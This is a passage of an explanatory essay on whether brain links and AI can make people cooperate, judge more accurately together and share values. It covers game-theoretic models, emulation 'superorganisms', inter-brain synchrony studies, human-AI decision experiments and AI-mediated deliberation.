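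The required *q* is higher if honest players sometimes misread each other. If they do so a tenth of the time, they earn 2.89 on average, and the required *q* rises to about 0.53. If they misread each other half the time, as they would by tossing a coin, it rises to about 0.69, so a coin toss would not be accurate enough.

The calculation also assumes that Ana has honest partners. If most people defect, she will sometimes mistake one of them for a cooperator and get 0. Franssen (1994) added this kind of accidental exploitation to Gauthier's argument in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. Let *x* be the share of the population that cooperates with apparent cooperators. On average, Ana then gets 3*x* + *q*(1 − *x*) if she does the same and (5 − 4*q*)*x* + (1 − *x*) if she defects. When *q* is 0.6, cooperating is better for her only if more than half the population already does it. The required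 share falls to a fifth when *q* is 0.75 and to about 6 per cent when *q* is 0.9. Better mind-reading would therefore help most at the start, when few people are cooperating. Franssen also objected that Gauthier's argument may hold only for one rational newcomer among people who follow simple rules. If everyone is calculating, each person's best choice depends on whether the others decide to become cooperators or defectors.

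Many philosophers also doubt that a rational person could stick to the plan. Once Ben has judged Ana to be honest and made his choice, she would still gain 2 by cheating. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out that Gauthier never specified a mechanism that would stop her. A brain link might supply part of that mechanism by showing Ben what Ana intends, but she could sincerely intend to cooperate while he was looking and then change her mind. The link would have to reveal a lasting disposition or monitor her intentions until she acted.

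Computer programs avoid this difficulty if nobody can alter them after they have read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two such programs can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. The simplest program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 each, and an owner who swaps in a cheating version gets 1. But even a harmless difference, such as a renamed variable, makes both programs defect, so later researchers designed programs that search for a proof that the other will cooperate. A person merged with an AI could not fully use either method, because the human half has no code to read.

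### When only one player can read

Now suppose that Ben can read Ana but she cannot read him, and that he can fine her 2 points whenever he detects her disobeying. He demands that she keep to the limit while he exceeds it. If she submits, she gets 0. If she defies him, she gets 1 but is fined with probability *q*, so she averages 1 − 2*q*. That average is below 0 when *q* exceeds one half, so Ana submits, and Ben gets 5 while she gets 0.

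Accuracy above one half was also enough for honest players to deter cheats when both could read each other. The same device can therefore support fair cooperation or exploitation, depending on who can use it. From outside, Ana behaves just as she did in the fair version, keeping to the limit every time. The pair produces 5 points in total, compared with 2 if both had defected, so an operator could truthfully claim that the system had reduced conflict and raised output.

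Punishment can also make up for poor mind-reading. With a fine of 10, Ana submits once *q* passes one tenth, so a crude device backed by a harsh penalty would control her as well as a precise one. An employer might threaten dismissal based on a very doubtful brain scan. A company may also be able to get a one-way view of its staff without implants, by inspecting what they ask an AI assistant it provides.

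Ben would find it harder to use his fine to make Ana keep to the limit when he did so himself. She would get 3 for honesty and 5 for cheating, less the fine of 2 if he noticed, so cheating would never leave her worse off. He would need a bigger fine or some other deterrent, because she gives up 2 points by not cheating an honest partner but only 1 by obeying a cheat. Other payoffs would change these numbers, so this is not a general law, but a fine can be large enough to make a player submit to a cheat and still be too small to make her treat an honest partner fairly. If both players could read each other and both faced a fine of 4, each would do better by being honest once *q* passed one half.

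### Copies that count as one

Ana and Ben might also cooperate because neither cares which of them gets the points. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) examined this possibility for whole brain emulations, software models that would copy a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has made one, but if they existed, people could duplicate them like any other file. Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

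In the fishing game, a superorganism would compare the totals, which are 6 if both members cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, and choose 6. But if defecting against a cooperating partner yielded 7 instead of 5, the largest total would come from one member defecting while the other cooperated. The superorganism would then choose that outcome, and the member left with 0 would not object, whereas ordinary friends might well settle for 3 each.

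Shulman thought willingness to be deleted would be very valuable. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, so that no copy worked tired. The owner could also test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to this, while emulations that cared about their survival would try to escape. In a market where wages had fallen to the cost of running the software, even a modest advantage of this kind could let superorganisms drive out all their competitors.

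Some people might consent to deletion if they shared the philosopher Derek Parfit's view, which Shulman cites, that psychological continuity matters and strict identity does not. They might think that being deleted while a copy from the previous night carried on was no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, a little over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. But the teleporter leaves only one successor, which is easier to accept as survival than being deleted while another copy lives on. Shulman therefore also relies on people who would die for a cause, and on training that would strengthen such loyalties in later copies.

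Loyal copies of one emulated mind could solve coordination problems that separate people fail to solve. An owner could test one emulation's loyalties exhaustively, make billions of copies and replace each with a fresh one before its values drifted. Shulman imagined a police force with one such copy for every other resident. It could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or maintain a permanent totalitarian state. The copies would cooperate perfectly in both cases, but the outcome for everyone else would depend on the original's values.

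Even without a tyrant, competition could remove much of what people value. Shulman feared that superorganisms under pressure to expand would make themselves more productive even at some risk of insanity or altered values. These changes could continue until earlier generations would have found nothing worthwhile in them. He suggested choosing and shaping the first emulations to be benevolent, and expected them to want a single global authority to restrain the competition. Whether such an authority would be welcome depends partly on how people chose its values and partly on whether a group mind is good to be part of.

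The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about emulations, thought Shulman underestimated the drawbacks of keeping values the same. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, he observes that teams and firms share values much better than nations do. Copies assigned to different jobs would adapt to them, and nobody may know how to merge what they had learned. Resetting the copies keeps them loyal but discards that learning, and a copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, since two people who badly want to meet can still wait in different places. Hanson expected property rights, contracts and trade to provide most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. He conceded that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for them to include a whole civilisation.

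Hanson probably relies too heavily on contracts in one respect, since contracts need enforcement, which Shulman's loyal police could do very well. But the specialisation Hanson describes is a serious obstacle to any group mind made of people, who start out with different memories and have no saved state to return to.

### Do synchronised brains cooperate more?

Neuroscientists have looked for a physical sign of cooperation by recording two brains at once. When activity in both brains rises and falls together, they call it inter-brain synchrony. This happens without any direct signal between the brains, since each person is responding to the other or to the same surroundings.

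The link between brain synchrony and cooperation appears very strong, though its measured strength varies enormously between studies. *Cooperative Behavior Evokes Interbrain Synchrony in the Prefrontal and Temporoparietal Cortex* (Czeszumski, Liang and colleagues, 2022) combined 13 studies with 890 participants, who built towers of wooden blocks, solved puzzles, sang or drew together while sensors measured blood oxygen through their scalps. Synchrony was higher during cooperation than in comparison conditions such as competing or working alone, by about two standard deviations (1.98, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.47 to 2.49), which is unusually large for an effect in psychology. The pattern of results hinted that some weak findings had gone unpublished, although a standard correction for this left the estimate unchanged.

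The figure also measures how much more brains synchronise when people cooperate, so it doesn't show that synchronising people's brains would make them cooperate more. Two people steadying the same tower see the same wobble at the same moment, so their brains would probably synchronise anyway. Czeszumski and colleagues also excluded prisoner's dilemma studies, so participants in the studies they included had little to gain by betraying a partner. *Inter-brain plasticity as a biological mechanism of change in psychotherapy* does cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which players with greater synchrony cooperated more, but this is still a correlation.

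Synchrony between brains is no sign of good intentions. In *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration*, researchers recorded brain activity in 40 pairs who sometimes cooperated honestly and sometimes corruptly. In the temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people think about what others are thinking, the average correlation between partners' brains was 0.22 during corrupt cooperation, 0.12 during honest cooperation and 0.05 at rest. In part of the prefrontal cortex, the correlation was higher during honest cooperation (0.19) than during corrupt cooperation (0.13). Synchrony need not make a team competent, either. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists find a teamwork paradox*, reports that when people played a video game together, their brain activity aligned but their results did not necessarily improve.

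Researchers have to change synchrony to find out whether it causes cooperation. The most relevant experiment is *Non-invasive dual-brain stimulation facilitates social cooperation through enhancing interpersonal neural synchronization* (2025), in which 81 pairs played a prisoner's dilemma while some received a weak direct current over the right temporoparietal junction. Stimulating both players raised their synchrony, but stimulating only one player, stimulating a different area, or giving sham stimulation did not. Pairs given real stimulation cooperated more and earned more between them than pairs given sham stimulation.

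This is the best evidence so far that stimulating two brains can make people cooperate when cheating would benefit them, but synchrony may not have been the cause. The current may have made each player think harder about the other, with synchrony as a by-product. If so, the players were more like those in Hu and colleagues' experiment than like a joined pair. Other laboratories also need to repeat the result.

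Most other stimulation studies have tested coordination, in which both partners want the same outcome and neither is tempted to cheat. Their results conflict:

- As *Motor Learning Based on Oscillatory Brain Activity Using Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation* recounts, pairs tapped their fingers in better time when both received matching currents over the area that controls movement. The benefit appeared at 20 cycles per second and not at 10 or 2.
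- Szymanski, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation*, stimulated 38 pairs of women who were trying to drum in time, at a slower frequency and over different areas. It made their drumming worse.
- *Sensory multi-brain stimulation enhances dyadic cooperative behavior* (2025) describes pairs who received rhythmic sensory stimulation at 16 or 40 cycles per second. Their synchrony rose and they stayed coordinated for longer than pairs without it. But a shared beat might help people keep time whatever it does to their brains.
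- *Interpersonal Synchronization of Autonomic Physiology via Mere Visual Contact* includes an experiment in which pairs sat face to face while receiving matched, opposed or sham currents. The researchers saw no effect on how the pairs behaved.

*Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, a review, found seven brain-stimulation studies of pairs. Three of those using alternating current never measured synchrony, so they could not have shown that it was responsible even if they had worked. The evidence that stimulation can help a pair coordinate is therefore mixed, and the claim that it can stop them cheating rests mainly on one experiment.

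### Loyalty to the group and hostility to outsiders

Even a perfect link would guarantee cooperation only among the people it joined. Suppose that everyone in Ana's village joined one group mind and everyone in Ben's village joined another. Neighbours would no longer cheat each other. But if neither group cared about the other or could read its thoughts, the two villages would face the same payoffs that Ana and Ben did, and both would overfish the lake. Altman's "one team" would avoid this problem only if it included everyone.

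The rivalry could also become more dangerous, because loyalty helps groups fight. *Intergroup conflict*, a review covering humans and other animals, identifies cooperation within groups as key to how conflicts between them start and escalate. Chimpanzees that groom one another and share food before meeting a rival group can strengthen the ties that let them fight together. People are usually more willing to defend their group than to attack another. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* explains that attacks often fail because the attackers coordinate badly, and reports that oxytocin improved their coordination. A brain link might also help attackers coordinate, and so remove one of the things that has kept groups from harming each other.

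Pearce recognises this danger in oxytocin and proposes widening "us" to include every being that can feel. That would work in the game, since a large enough *w* towards everyone leaves no outsiders to cheat. But the people who most need this change are the least likely to volunteer for it, and a group that adopted it alone would be easy to exploit.

Deterrence works much less well against a group whose members are loyal enough not to mind dying. Shulman gives an extreme example in which two powers could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own lives would fear this, which helps to keep the peace. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine and rebuild its numbers from saved copies, using the spoils of war.

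He proposes that the rivals inspect each other. Each superorganism would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would look everywhere for treaty violations, and any member could raise the alarm independently. The teams could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass secrets home, and regular resets to an earlier saved state would erase what they had learned. Both sides could then admit inspectors without revealing their defences. Human inspectors with brain implants could also search and raise the alarm, but nobody could make them forget what they had seen.

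## Do people linked through machines think better together?

Linking people can make their combined judgement more accurate if they make different mistakes, but even a group that cooperates perfectly can agree on something false. If everyone consults the same source, each person may become more accurate while the group becomes less so. No brain link yet carries enough information to test these effects properly (BrainNet's messages were single bits), so the evidence comes from people who saw one another's answers on a screen or worked with an AI. Most of this evidence concerns questions with a right answer, unlike the political disputes that some people hope AI can mediate.

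### Why a group can beat its members

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1944 survey in which soldiers guessed when the Second World War would reach an armistice. The average guess was more accurate than 85 per cent of the individual guesses. An average can be accurate even when most guesses are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

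An exact rule, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, connects the accuracy of the average to the spread of the guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each guess and the group's mean. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110. Their mean is 95, which has a squared error of 25. Their individual squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250, and the diversity is 225. The mean's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error, but it is much smaller only if they disagree.

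How much error cancels in a large group depends on *ρ*, the correlation between two people's errors over many questions. It is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Suppose that nobody tends to guess too high or too low overall, and that each person's error has variance *σ*². The mean of *n* guesses then has an error variance of *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The mean of *m* fully independent guesses has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

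*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 1,000 people whose errors correlate at 0.2, *m* is 1,000 divided by 200.8, or about five. Adding another million people would barely increase *m*, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is five here.

| People | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

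A shared AI adviser can raise *ρ* a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people make independent errors, and an AI makes errors of the same typical size, independent of theirs. If each person moves a third of the way from their own answer to the AI's, any two people's errors correlate at 0.2, because both contain a third of the AI's error. Each person's typical error falls by about a quarter, so everyone has a good reason to use the adviser. But the typical error of the group's average rises about tenfold, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

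Real people are never fully independent, since they read the same news and share many biases, and this strengthens the case for the adviser. If their errors already correlated at 0.2, the same adviser would leave the group's average about as accurate as before. An adviser with errors half as large would cut the group's error by about a quarter. So a common adviser can help a group that already thinks alike, as long as it is accurate and its mistakes differ from the group's.

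### Seeing other people's answers

The simplest link between people shows them what the others think. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

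When students could see other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but their collective error did not fall significantly. The right answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. In a group of 12, the side of the right answer with fewer estimates can hold at most six, and it held about one fewer when students had seen other answers. The students still became more confident, so anyone asking such a group for advice would have found more agreement and more certainty without getting a significantly better answer.

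Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds seems too pessimistic. If diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, Page's theorem implies that the members have become more accurate on average. Becker notes that a later reanalysis of the students' answers confirmed this. His simulations suggest the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the group's average.

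Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published an experiment in 2017 that tested whether the shape of the network matters. They recruited 1,360 people online. 520 joined decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, and 520 joined centralised ones, where one randomly chosen member had far more connections than anyone else. The other 320 worked alone. Each network had 40 members, who answered questions such as how many sweets were in a jar. They then saw the average answer of their direct connections and could revise their own answer twice.

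In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers shrank by 43 per cent, yet the error of the group's average fell by 10 per cent and the average individual's error by 23 per cent. People who worked alone improved by only 3 per cent when they revised, and their collective answers didn't improve. The networks did better because people with good first answers changed them less, so those answers had more influence on the rest of the group. This may not happen with every kind of question, since Becker found in a second experiment, on financial forecasts, that the groups settled on the average of their first answers.

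In the centralised networks, the group followed the person in the middle. The error of the group's average fell by 43 per cent when that person's first answer was on the same side of the average as the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it was on the other side. The further the central person's answer was from the average, the further the average then moved, with a correlation of 0.92. Accurate people elsewhere in the network stuck to their answers, but this no longer helped much.

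However, a dominant central person can sometimes make a group more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich and 2017 data, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022). They modelled a group's answer as *ω* times the central person's estimate plus (1 − *ω*) times the simple average, so everyone has equal influence at *ω* = 0 and only the central person's estimate counts at *ω* = 1. Equal influence worked better when the first guesses clustered evenly around a middle value, but centralised influence worked better when a few guesses were wildly high. Those guesses distort a simple average, and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them.

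The Zurich students' guesses at Switzerland's population density show how large this distortion can get. The right answer was 184 people per square kilometre, but their average guess was 2,644. If a person who guessed 130 had a third of the influence, the group's answer would fall to about 1,800, which is still far too high. The median, the middle guess in order of size, was 130. Software that connects people could report the median, which limits the effect of wild guesses without putting anyone in charge.

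### When people take advice from an AI

Research on people working with AI has mostly tested a person who receives a machine's suggestion and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the systems were far weaker than today's. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

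The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

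As AI has improved, more tasks have probably become like the hotel review task. This weakens the usual assurance that a human with the final say will catch the machine's errors. People may still have reason to check, because these experiments measured accuracy, and a person may also need to refuse an accurate system that serves somebody else's aims.

The type of task mattered too. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 standard deviations when they chose between fixed options, but did better by 0.19 when they created something such as text or images. That gain came from only 34 measurements and could easily be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, and they showed a small gain that could also be chance.

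Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from an AI made no significant difference, although designers often hope they will make its mistakes easier to correct. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalysed the same 74 papers, offers a reason. In most of the studies, participants never learned whether their decisions were right. Explanations were associated with better results than either the human or the AI alone when participants got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. People who cannot learn which explanations to trust may simply be persuaded by them. The studies also differed in other ways, so testing this would require an experiment that varies the feedback directly.

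Tong argues that lasting gains come when AI works as an internal part of a person's own thinking, which favours merging. These experiments give some reason to doubt this. The good pairs did well because the person could compare two answers and choose. A person who experienced the AI's suggestion as their own idea would have nothing to compare it with.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice in 35 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the doctor. The benefit was greatest for diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where unaided doctors did worst. Doctors also sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. If a doctor initially gets 60 out of 100 diagnoses right and corrects 40 per cent of the rest, that adds 16 correct diagnoses.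 The advice would do net harm only if it led the doctor to abandon more than 16 of the original 60.

### Combining doctors and models without letting them confer

Doctors and AI systems can also work together without seeing each other's answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had already submitted to an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models released in 2023 and early 2024, then used a formula to combine the models' answers with the doctors'.

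Every doctor and model supplied a ranked list of possible diagnoses. First place on a list earned one point, second place half a point, third place a third, and so on. The researchers then weighted the points by accuracy on other cases, using one weight for all doctors and a separate weight for each model. Suppose three equally weighted lists each put a different disease first, but all put the same disease second. That disease wins with 1.5 points, compared with one point for each first choice. The right diagnosis tends to get points from several lists, while wrong answers are spread across thousands of diseases.

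The five models together outperformed 85 per cent of the doctors. Even so, adding a single doctor's list made each model more accurate, and mixed groups of doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases. In about a third of those, an individual doctor listed it, usually in first place. When a doctor missed the diagnosis, a model listed it in 31 to 51 per cent of cases.

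Doctors helped because their mistakes were different from the models'. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than a doctor and a model did. The formula for independent judgements suggests that five equally accurate models whose errors correlated at 0.6 (an invented figure) would be worth about 1.47 independent judgements. A sixth such model would raise that to 1.5, while an equally accurate person with independent errors would raise it to 2.47 if the system weighted their judgement correctly.

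The study's cases came from a platform used for medical education, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as a likely upper bound for what clinics could expect. Doctors' input helped the best model least, so it may help the much stronger models of 2026 even less. But the result shows that weaker judges can help a stronger one do better, which mostly did not happen with the pairs in the earlier experiments. This probably worked partly because the doctors committed to an answer before any machine could influence them, and partly because a formula decided how much weight each answer got.

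### Does AI make ideas more alike?

Models that make the same wrong diagnoses might also show similar tastes and produce similar stories and plans. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for a perfect match. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

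Answers to the same request are bound to have a lot in common, so in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity score of about 0.11, while answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, score about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those differing pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of same-request pairs in the original study, which used a setting meant to increase variety. Pairs scoring above 0.8 are therefore still two to three times as common as expected, but there is much less sameness than the raw scores suggest.

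The original study's most striking example was the comparison of time to a river, and Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. Of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent used a river. Many of the rest used a sculptor, a pickpocket or a weaver, and some answers offered several images at once. The answers were still heavily concentrated on one idea, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without a sample of human answers, nobody can tell whether the models are less original than their users.

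Schaeffer and colleagues also increased the variety just by changing the request. They told a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. Among answers that a language model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The answers were also more spread out by several mathematical measures. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and the study did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

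Combining people and machines can also widen the range of answers. In the diagnosis study, people named 9,218 distinct conditions, and people and models together named 18,130, although the models' answers include some from trial versions of their instructions. Most of these conditions were wrong for the patient, but the wider range helped because the formula could pick out the right ones.

Neither paper on sameness measured whether people who use AI come to think more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests from paid online workers, but dropped the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. If they were right, people's answers can become more alike without any change in how people think, because people can submit a model's ideas as their own. Similar model outputs also cannot show whether months of using AI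 narrow the ideas people have without it.

### What a good link would need

Linking people through machines helps most when they form a judgement before seeing anyone else's, when their advisers make different mistakes, when nobody's answer dominates, and when everyone later finds out who was right. Software can easily ensure that people judge first; for instance, a hospital could hide the AI's diagnosis until the doctor has entered one. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second doctor only if the first disagrees with the AI or is unsure, which would keep most of the benefit without doubling the work.

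Closer links would make independent judgement harder. If an implant offered suggestions while a person was still thinking, that person might never form an independent first answer to record. Two people who shared memories through the exocortex that Sotala and Valpola propose would also share any errors in those memories, even if each kept a separate stream of attention. An economist who could draw on a physicist's knowledge without asking would lose the conversation in which one of them might have noticed a mistake. A link that people could switch on after making up their own minds would probably make a group wiser than one that was always on.

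Choosing among several AI suppliers would help less than might be expected from the number of brands, because different companies' models make many of the same errors. The models would need to make different errors, and a buyer can test for this by comparing their mistakes on questions with known answers.

A model that advises everyone is the centre of a network even if its users never talk to each other. If each user moves a third of the way towards its answer, an operator who shifts that answer by 30 points, by mistake or on purpose, shifts the population's average by 10. Users who compared answers would find that they agreed more than before and, if they were like the Zurich students, would feel more confident. If the model were later trained on their answers, its own mistake could appear in the training data as public opinion.

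## Can people and machines share one set of values without someone imposing it?

People can often agree on particular statements or rules without anyone forcing them. But nobody has found a way to combine everyone's values into a single set without relying on choices made by whoever runs the process. Some proposals look for agreement that already exists, some try to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and some would change people so that they agree. The further a proposal moves from what people say they want, the harder it is for them to tell whether whoever runs the process got their values right.

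### Finding agreement that already exists

The best-tested attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would come to agree if they debated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

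The people in a group, usually five, never talk to each other. Each spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts. The participants then rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts for them to rank.

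In each of 75 groups, one participant competed with the machine as mediator, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for each of their statements the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. That margin is modest, and a professional mediator might have done better than these amateurs, but the machine produced its statements in seconds.

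The machine also changed some people's minds. The gap in size between the two sides of a group grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. The machine therefore creates some of the agreement as well as finding it, so a biased mediator could move people towards its own side.

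In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, separate groups often shifted their views in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, though views on Brexit did not change. The groups might have recognised the better argument, or the machine might have nudged them. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the direction in which its members' views shifted. That is reassuring, but the test could miss a statement that took a middle position while presenting one side's reasons more persuasively.

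The statements reflected minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The 2026 paper *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays an objection from the scholar Volpe, who reads Habermas as never having wanted people to steer a debate towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement could be useful to a parliament, but it would not give a machine one set of values to act on.

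### Asking the public to write an AI's principles

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project with the Collective Intelligence Project in which members of the public wrote one instead. The project recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and cast 38,252 votes on them.

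Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group contains two-thirds of the voters. If 95 per cent of that group and 50 per cent of the other support a statement, it has 80 per cent support overall but scores only 0.475. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement, which had strong support in both groups, would be included.

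*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this by letting the smaller group block what the larger one wants, but it protects only groups that the software identifies. A religious minority of 3 per cent, spread across both groups, would hardly affect any score.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's version did about as well at mathematics and language as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

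Still, the researchers made many choices. They screened out people who had not heard of generative AI, wrote 21 opening statements, merged similar ideas, and set the cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was sensible at the time, but many people would see whether an AI should report crimes as a moral question, and an AI agent with an email account could now report them.

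Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. Principles of honesty and kindness do not settle what an AI should tell a dying patient who is hoping for good news. People can agree on every principle and still disagree about most hard cases, so agreement on principles probably overstates how far people share values.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several sensitive requests. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers by applying the company's published rules for its models, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The model's earlier training on human preferences may have raised that figure, so it is weaker evidence that people would agree with the rules themselves. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and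 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The public's answers were advisory, and OpenAI decided what to change. After an internal review, it adopted some of the changes these answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. The company was open about all this and acknowledged that no single default can satisfy everyone on some questions.

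Other recent work tries to include more people. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggest a way to scale it up to 1,000 residents. They would seat residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, find common ground at each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage, which is an advantage over one enormous summary.

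But whoever assigned the seats would gain power. If each stage followed the majority, six people could decide the result at a table, six tables could decide it for a cluster, and six clusters could decide it for the whole assembly. So 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed people could defeat the other 784. Using a machine to find common ground would reduce this danger, and random seating would mostly remove it.

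*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have little time to read, write and return to a debate. This would, in a sense, let far more people take part. But a company that supplied both the representatives and the mediator would be using its own models to state everyone's views as well as combine them.

### When majorities go in a circle

Even a perfectly honest mediator may find that a group has no single preference. Suppose three equal groups are choosing the top priority for an AI adviser that everyone will share, and they rank the options like this:

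| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | A | B | C |
| **Group 2** | B | C | A |
| **Group 3** | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So whichever option is chosen, two-thirds of the people would have preferred the same alternative.

If the groups vote on two options at a time, the person who sets the order can obtain any result:

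- To get A, put B against C first. B wins, then loses to A.
- To get B, put C against A first. C wins, then loses to B.
- To get C, put A against B first. A wins, then loses to C.

Nobody needs to miscount or threaten anyone. The operator can truthfully announce that a majority chose the winner in a free vote.

Groups that know the order of the votes can respond by voting strategically. If B faces C first, group 2 can see that its favourite, B, would then lose to A, its least favourite. It can vote for C instead, and C then beats A. But an operator who wants C and expects this can choose that order.

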